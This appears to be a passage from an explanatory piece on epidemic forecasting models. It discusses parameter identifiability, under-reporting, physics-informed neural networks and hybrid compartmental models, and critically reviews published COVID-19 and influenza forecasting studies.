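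The share of infections that health services report is similarly hard to estimate. If they report a constant share $p$, the reported count $pI$ grows at the same rate $\beta-\gamma$ whatever $p$ is. *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data* (2020) concludes that $p$ cannot be estimated early on but can be once growth is no longer exponential.

Suppose a town of 100,000 people has reported 6,000 cases and $R_0$ is 2. If half of all infections are reported, 12,000 people have been infected and most of the epidemic is still to come. If a tenth are reported, 60,000 have been infected and the peak has passed. Reported cases would have looked similar in both epidemics early on, but by this point the curve should show which reporting rate is right, provided that testing and behaviour have not changed.

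A parameter is structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it. *Structural Identifiability and Observability of Compartmental Models of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2020) surveyed published models and found that the transmission and recovery rates were identifiable in only about two thirds of them. A model whose rates are not identifiable can still be useful for quantities that the data do determine, such as the early growth rate.

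Whether a model's parameters can be identified also depends on what the forecaster knows about the start of the outbreak. For one COVID-19 model, *A Tutorial on Structural Identifiability of Epidemic Models Using StructuralIdentifiability.jl* (2025) shows that three parameters cannot be determined even from perfect records of new symptomatic cases and deaths. All three become identifiable if the initial number of people in each compartment is known, but it rarely is in a real outbreak.

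### Parameters that absorb error

During COVID-19, contacts and variants changed so much that modellers let the transmission rate $\beta$ vary over time. This makes a model more realistic, but slowing growth no longer indicates how many people remain susceptible, because a fall in $\beta$ could also explain it. Suppose the recovery rate $\gamma$ is 0.2 per day, everyone is susceptible at first, and growth slows from 0.2 to 0.05 per day. Then $\beta S/N$ must have fallen from 0.4 to 0.25. If $\beta$ is still 0.4, only 62.5% of people remain susceptible. If 90% are still susceptible, $\beta$ must have fallen by about 31%, to 0.28.

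A model can fit the slowdown exactly whether it attributes it to immunity or to people avoiding one another, but the two explanations have different implications for policy. If people were avoiding one another, a return to normal would raise growth to 0.16 per day, whereas if immunity caused the slowdown, there is no change in behaviour to reverse. *Semiparametric Bayesian Inference for the Transmission Dynamics of COVID-19* (2020) constructs two such epidemics with the same starting conditions and identical confirmed cases on every day, but different transmission rates and reproduction numbers.

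A parameter can also make up for a fault elsewhere in the model. Kandula, Yamana and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of mechanistic and statistical methods in forecasting influenza-like illness*, report that their mechanistic models ran out of susceptible people during large regional outbreaks in 2016–17. ILI was still rising, so the researchers increased the susceptible population by hand. This was sensible for forecasting, but they chose the new number to let the modeled outbreak keep growing, not by measuring immunity. An automatic fitting procedure can make a similar correction without anyone noticing.

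### The loss of a physics-informed network

A physics-informed neural network is a hybrid that uses transmission equations during training. In its basic form, the only input is the date, and the outputs are the numbers of susceptible, infected and recovered people, $\hat S$, $\hat I$ and $\hat R$. If $y_i$ is the observed number of infected people on date $t_i$, the loss for the SIR model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
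L={}&\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(\hat I(t_i)-y_i\bigr)^2\\
&+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Bigl[\Bigl(\hat S'+\frac{\beta\hat S\hat I}{N}\Bigr)^2+\Bigl(\hat I'-\frac{\beta\hat S\hat I}{N}+\gamma\hat I\Bigr)^2+\bigl(\hat R'-\gamma\hat I\bigr)^2\Bigr].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the ordinary data error. The second penalizes the network for violating the SIR equations on $m$ chosen dates. Primes denote daily rates of change, which the training software calculates from the network. The software can also adjust $\beta$ and $\gamma$ along with the weights. A small $\lambda$ gives an ordinary network, while a very large one forces the outputs to follow the equations almost exactly.

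The penalty discourages the network from fitting noise. With $\beta=0.5$, $\gamma=0.25$, 1,000 infected people and 80% of the population susceptible, the SIR equations give a rise of 150 infections a day. Suppose the network could match an unusually high count only if its curve rose by 250 a day. That differs from the equations by 100, so with $\lambda=0.1$ the penalty would add $0.1\times100^2=1{,}000$ to that day's loss. A smoother curve that followed the equations but missed the count by 20 would add only $20^2=400$, so training favours the smoother curve. The chosen dates can also lie in the future, where an ordinary network has no data to constrain its curve.

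This protection largely disappears if $\beta$ can take any value on any day. A rise of 250 a day satisfies the equations if $\beta$ is 0.625 on that day, so the network can fit the noise as a burst of transmission. To prevent this, the forecaster must also restrict how $\beta$ changes, for example with a penalty on large weights.

### A test on COVID-19 in California

*Physics-informed deep learning for infectious disease forecasting* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a larger version on weekly COVID-19 cases, deaths and hospital admissions in California. The model combines nine transmission equations with two small networks that have about 11,000 weights in total. One network produces the nine quantities in the equations, and the other produces the transmission rate, mobility and vaccine doses. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 and added a weight penalty.

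They first trained the model on 17 weeks of data from July 2020 and forecast the next four, then repeatedly added a week of data and retrained it until April 2022. The table gives average absolute errors relative to those of the last-value forecast. GISST is a mechanistic model that uses the same compartmental equations, and the plain network has no equations.

| Model | Cases, 1 week | Cases, 4 weeks | Deaths, 1 week | Deaths, 4 weeks | Admissions, 1 week | Admissions, 4 weeks |
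|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed | 0.75 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Plain network | 0.91 | 1.65 | 1.32 | 1.84 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| GISST | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| GRU | 0.89 | 0.90 | 1.22 | 1.03 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
| Transformer | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 1.04 |

The physics-informed network had about half the plain network's four-week error for cases and deaths. This is good evidence that the equations help a network that only receives the date, since it has little else to guide it beyond the last observation. The physics-informed network improved on the GRU by only 6% for cases four weeks ahead. At that horizon, GISST was more accurate than the physics-informed network for cases and far more accurate for deaths, so the neural network did not clearly improve on fitting the equations conventionally.

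Even the physics-informed model's lead over the other networks is uncertain. Qian and colleagues chose its settings by comparing forecast scores and describe no separate validation period. They trained the LSTM, GRU and transformer for 10,000 passes through at most 89 weeks of data, which may have made them overfit. They also set the width of the physics-informed model's prediction intervals from its errors over the whole test period, which a forecaster could not have known in advance. Despite this advantage, its relative WIS for cases four weeks ahead was 0.94, worse than the GRU's 0.82.

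The equations alone did not prevent overfitting. When the researchers removed the weight penalty, accuracy fell by an average of 22% for cases, 9% for deaths and 43% for admissions. One would expect this of a model whose transmission rate can change freely.

The estimated transmission rate did not follow the reference values either. Qian and colleagues attribute this to a lack of information, because the data cover only three of the nine quantities and none of the three appears in the equations that contain $\beta$. When they gave the network a few of the reference values, its estimates roughly followed the rest. The reference values are also questionable, because Qian and colleagues derived them from the CDC's community transmission levels, which reflect case numbers and test results, not the rate at which each infected person passes on the virus. Still, the network forecast admissions fairly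 well even though its transmission rate could not be confirmed, so accurate forecasts are poor evidence that a hybrid's parameters are right.

### When the equations leave out a lockdown

Simulated epidemics allow a stricter test because the true parameters are known. In *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models*, Rama, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a physics-informed network and a mechanistic model the same equations, which divide the population into 16 age groups. They trained the network only once, on simulated epidemics with many values of $R_0$. At each forecast date, a statistical procedure searched for the parameter values that made the network's curve fit the data up to that date. *Forecasting Seasonal Influenza Epidemics with Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2025) used an earlier version of the network to forecast Italian influenza in the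 same way.

The researchers compared the two models on two simulated epidemics and on weekly deaths in London's first COVID-19 wave. The table shows the WIS relative to the last-value forecast, averaged over forecasts one to four weeks ahead, and the share of outcomes that fell inside the 90% intervals.

| Epidemic | WIS, network | WIS, mechanistic | Inside 90%, network | Inside 90%, mechanistic |
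|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, $R_0=1.5$ | 0.22 | 0.19 | 55% | 100% |
| Simulated, $R_0=2.0$ | 0.13 | 0.09 | 32% | 100% |
| London, 2020 | 2.63 | 3.88 | 39% | 44% |

On the simulated data, both models forecast far better than repeating the last value, and both estimated $R_0$ to within 2% when fitted to the whole epidemic. But Rama and colleagues had given them the correct equations and the correct durations, a latent period of 3.7 days and an infectious period of 2.5 days. Those durations are uncertain for a real disease, and errors in them change the estimate of $R_0$. If the infectious period were actually five days, early growth that gives an $R_0$ of 2.0 under the 2.5-day assumption would correspond to an $R_0$ of about 2.5.

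In London, both models were much worse than repeating the last value. While deaths were rising and around the peak, they typically forecast about twice the actual number one week ahead and four to seven times the actual number three or four weeks ahead. The equations had no term for the lockdown or voluntary changes in behaviour, so only a shortage of susceptible people could end the modelled wave. The two models also gave different dates for $R_t$ falling below 1, although they used the same equations and death data.

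Rama and colleagues suggest that the network did better than the mechanistic model in London because it can depart somewhat from the equations. This seems doubtful, since the London data changed only two numbers, $R_0$ and the average delay in reporting deaths, and left the network itself unchanged. The two models also used different statistical methods to estimate those numbers, which could explain the gap just as well. In any case, a single wave is weak evidence about which approach is generally better.

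A wrong equation can therefore do more harm than no equation. A time-varying transmission rate might have let the models follow the lockdown's effect once deaths began to reflect it, but it would also have absorbed any other error in the equations.

### Networks that set the parameters

Another kind of hybrid keeps the transmission equations exact and uses a trained function to set their parameters. Arık, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Sequence Learning for COVID-19 Forecasting*, describe an early version from Google. It extends the SIR model with compartments for undetected infections, hospital patients, intensive care and ventilators. Each rate depends on local data. For the transmission rate in place $i$ on day $t$, the formula is

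$$\beta_{i,t}=\sigma\bigl(c+b_i+\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x_{i,t}\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf x_{i,t}$ contains inputs such as mobility and school closures, $\mathbf w$ their weights, $c$ a constant for all places and $b_i$ a local adjustment. If the sum in brackets is −1, the rate is 0.27. If lower mobility reduces the sum to −1.5, the rate falls to 0.18.

All places share the same weights, and a penalty discourages large local adjustments, so the model learns from thousands of counties at once. Without that penalty, the model relied on the local adjustments instead of the inputs and forecast new weeks less accurately. A second penalty applies when the reproduction number exceeds 5, so it affects only extreme values.

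The model had the lowest error of five models on four of seven dates in May and June 2020 when forecasting state deaths two weeks ahead. In a separate test on corrected data, letting the rates depend on local inputs cut the error from 69.2 to 32.9 deaths on May 25, but only from 28.7 to 26.5 on June 8.

HG-DCM, a more recent hybrid, uses a neural network to choose the parameters of a conventional compartmental model, one set for each outbreak and place, and the compartmental model then calculates the forecast. The network is trained on past epidemics of diseases such as influenza, Ebola and SARS, together with the first weeks of the new one. In retrospective tests on early COVID-19 data, HG-DCM had clearly lower median errors than the compartmental model fitted alone when two to six weeks of data were available, but not when eight weeks were.

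HG-DCM reduces overfitting much as pretraining does, by drawing the parameters towards values that suited earlier epidemics. This makes extreme forecasts less likely, but it also changes what the parameters mean. An estimated infection rate for a new virus partly reflects influenza and SARS. It can differ clearly from the rate that the compartmental model estimates on its own, and the difference does not show which is closer to the truth.

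### Learned weights and "what if" questions

Google's researchers later tested their model live, making daily forecasts for the United States and Japan for eight weeks beginning in November 2020 (Arık, Shor and colleagues, 2021, *A prospective evaluation of AI-augmented epidemiology to forecast COVID-19*). The average error for total US deaths four weeks ahead was 1.4%, but most of those deaths had already occurred when the model made its forecasts. The error for new deaths alone was 7.1%. The model had a lower average absolute error on cumulative deaths than 32 of 33 other models from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, 13 of them by a statistically significant margin, but it ranked lower for cases.

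These results show that the hybrid could forecast deaths well, but they give little evidence about whether its explanations were right. When the researchers replaced the learned rates with constant ones, the error for deaths changed by 1.6%, with an uncertainty of 2.9%. The inputs meant to explain transmission therefore made no measurable difference to the accuracy of the death forecasts.

The rankings of the inputs also look partly accidental. In the US model, school closures ranked first for transmission from undetected cases and snowfall third. In the Japanese model, second place went to the standard error of a symptom survey, which measures the survey's precision and cannot itself affect transmission. It may have stood in for something else that changed over the same months. In their 2020 paper, Arık and colleagues had already cautioned that the weights gave only rough insights, because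 the analysis ignored correlations between inputs.

The model could also simulate policies if its inputs were changed. It predicted that closing schools would reduce infections more than any other single measure. But many American states closed schools, bars and other businesses within a few weeks of one another in March 2020, so it is hard to separate their effects using the data. The prediction depends heavily on the estimated effect of school closures on $\beta$, which is a regression weight with the same problems as any other attribution, even though the equations make the prediction look like a calculation from first principles.

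To check the simulations, Arık and colleagues gave the model the policies that governments had adopted after past forecast dates. This improved the forecasts for all but one date. The result shows that knowing the policies helps predict later cases and deaths, but not that the model would be right about a policy nobody adopted. The researchers acknowledge that such predictions have no ground truth, and that the 95% intervals with and without a policy often overlapped. A stronger test would compare places that closed schools at different times for reasons unrelated to their epidemics.

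Hybrids also make it harder to check in advance which parameters the data can determine, because the classical tests do not apply directly once a network is part of the equations, as Monika, Chouhan and Dhiman (2026) note in *Trends and Challenges in Neural-Augmented Epidemic Modelling*. A forecaster can still simulate epidemics with known transmission rates, add realistic reporting errors and see whether the hybrid recovers the rates. The forecaster can also train the hybrid several times from different random weights. If the forecasts agree across runs but the transmission rates do not, an official can use the forecasts to plan hospital beds but should not use the rates to decide whether to close schools.
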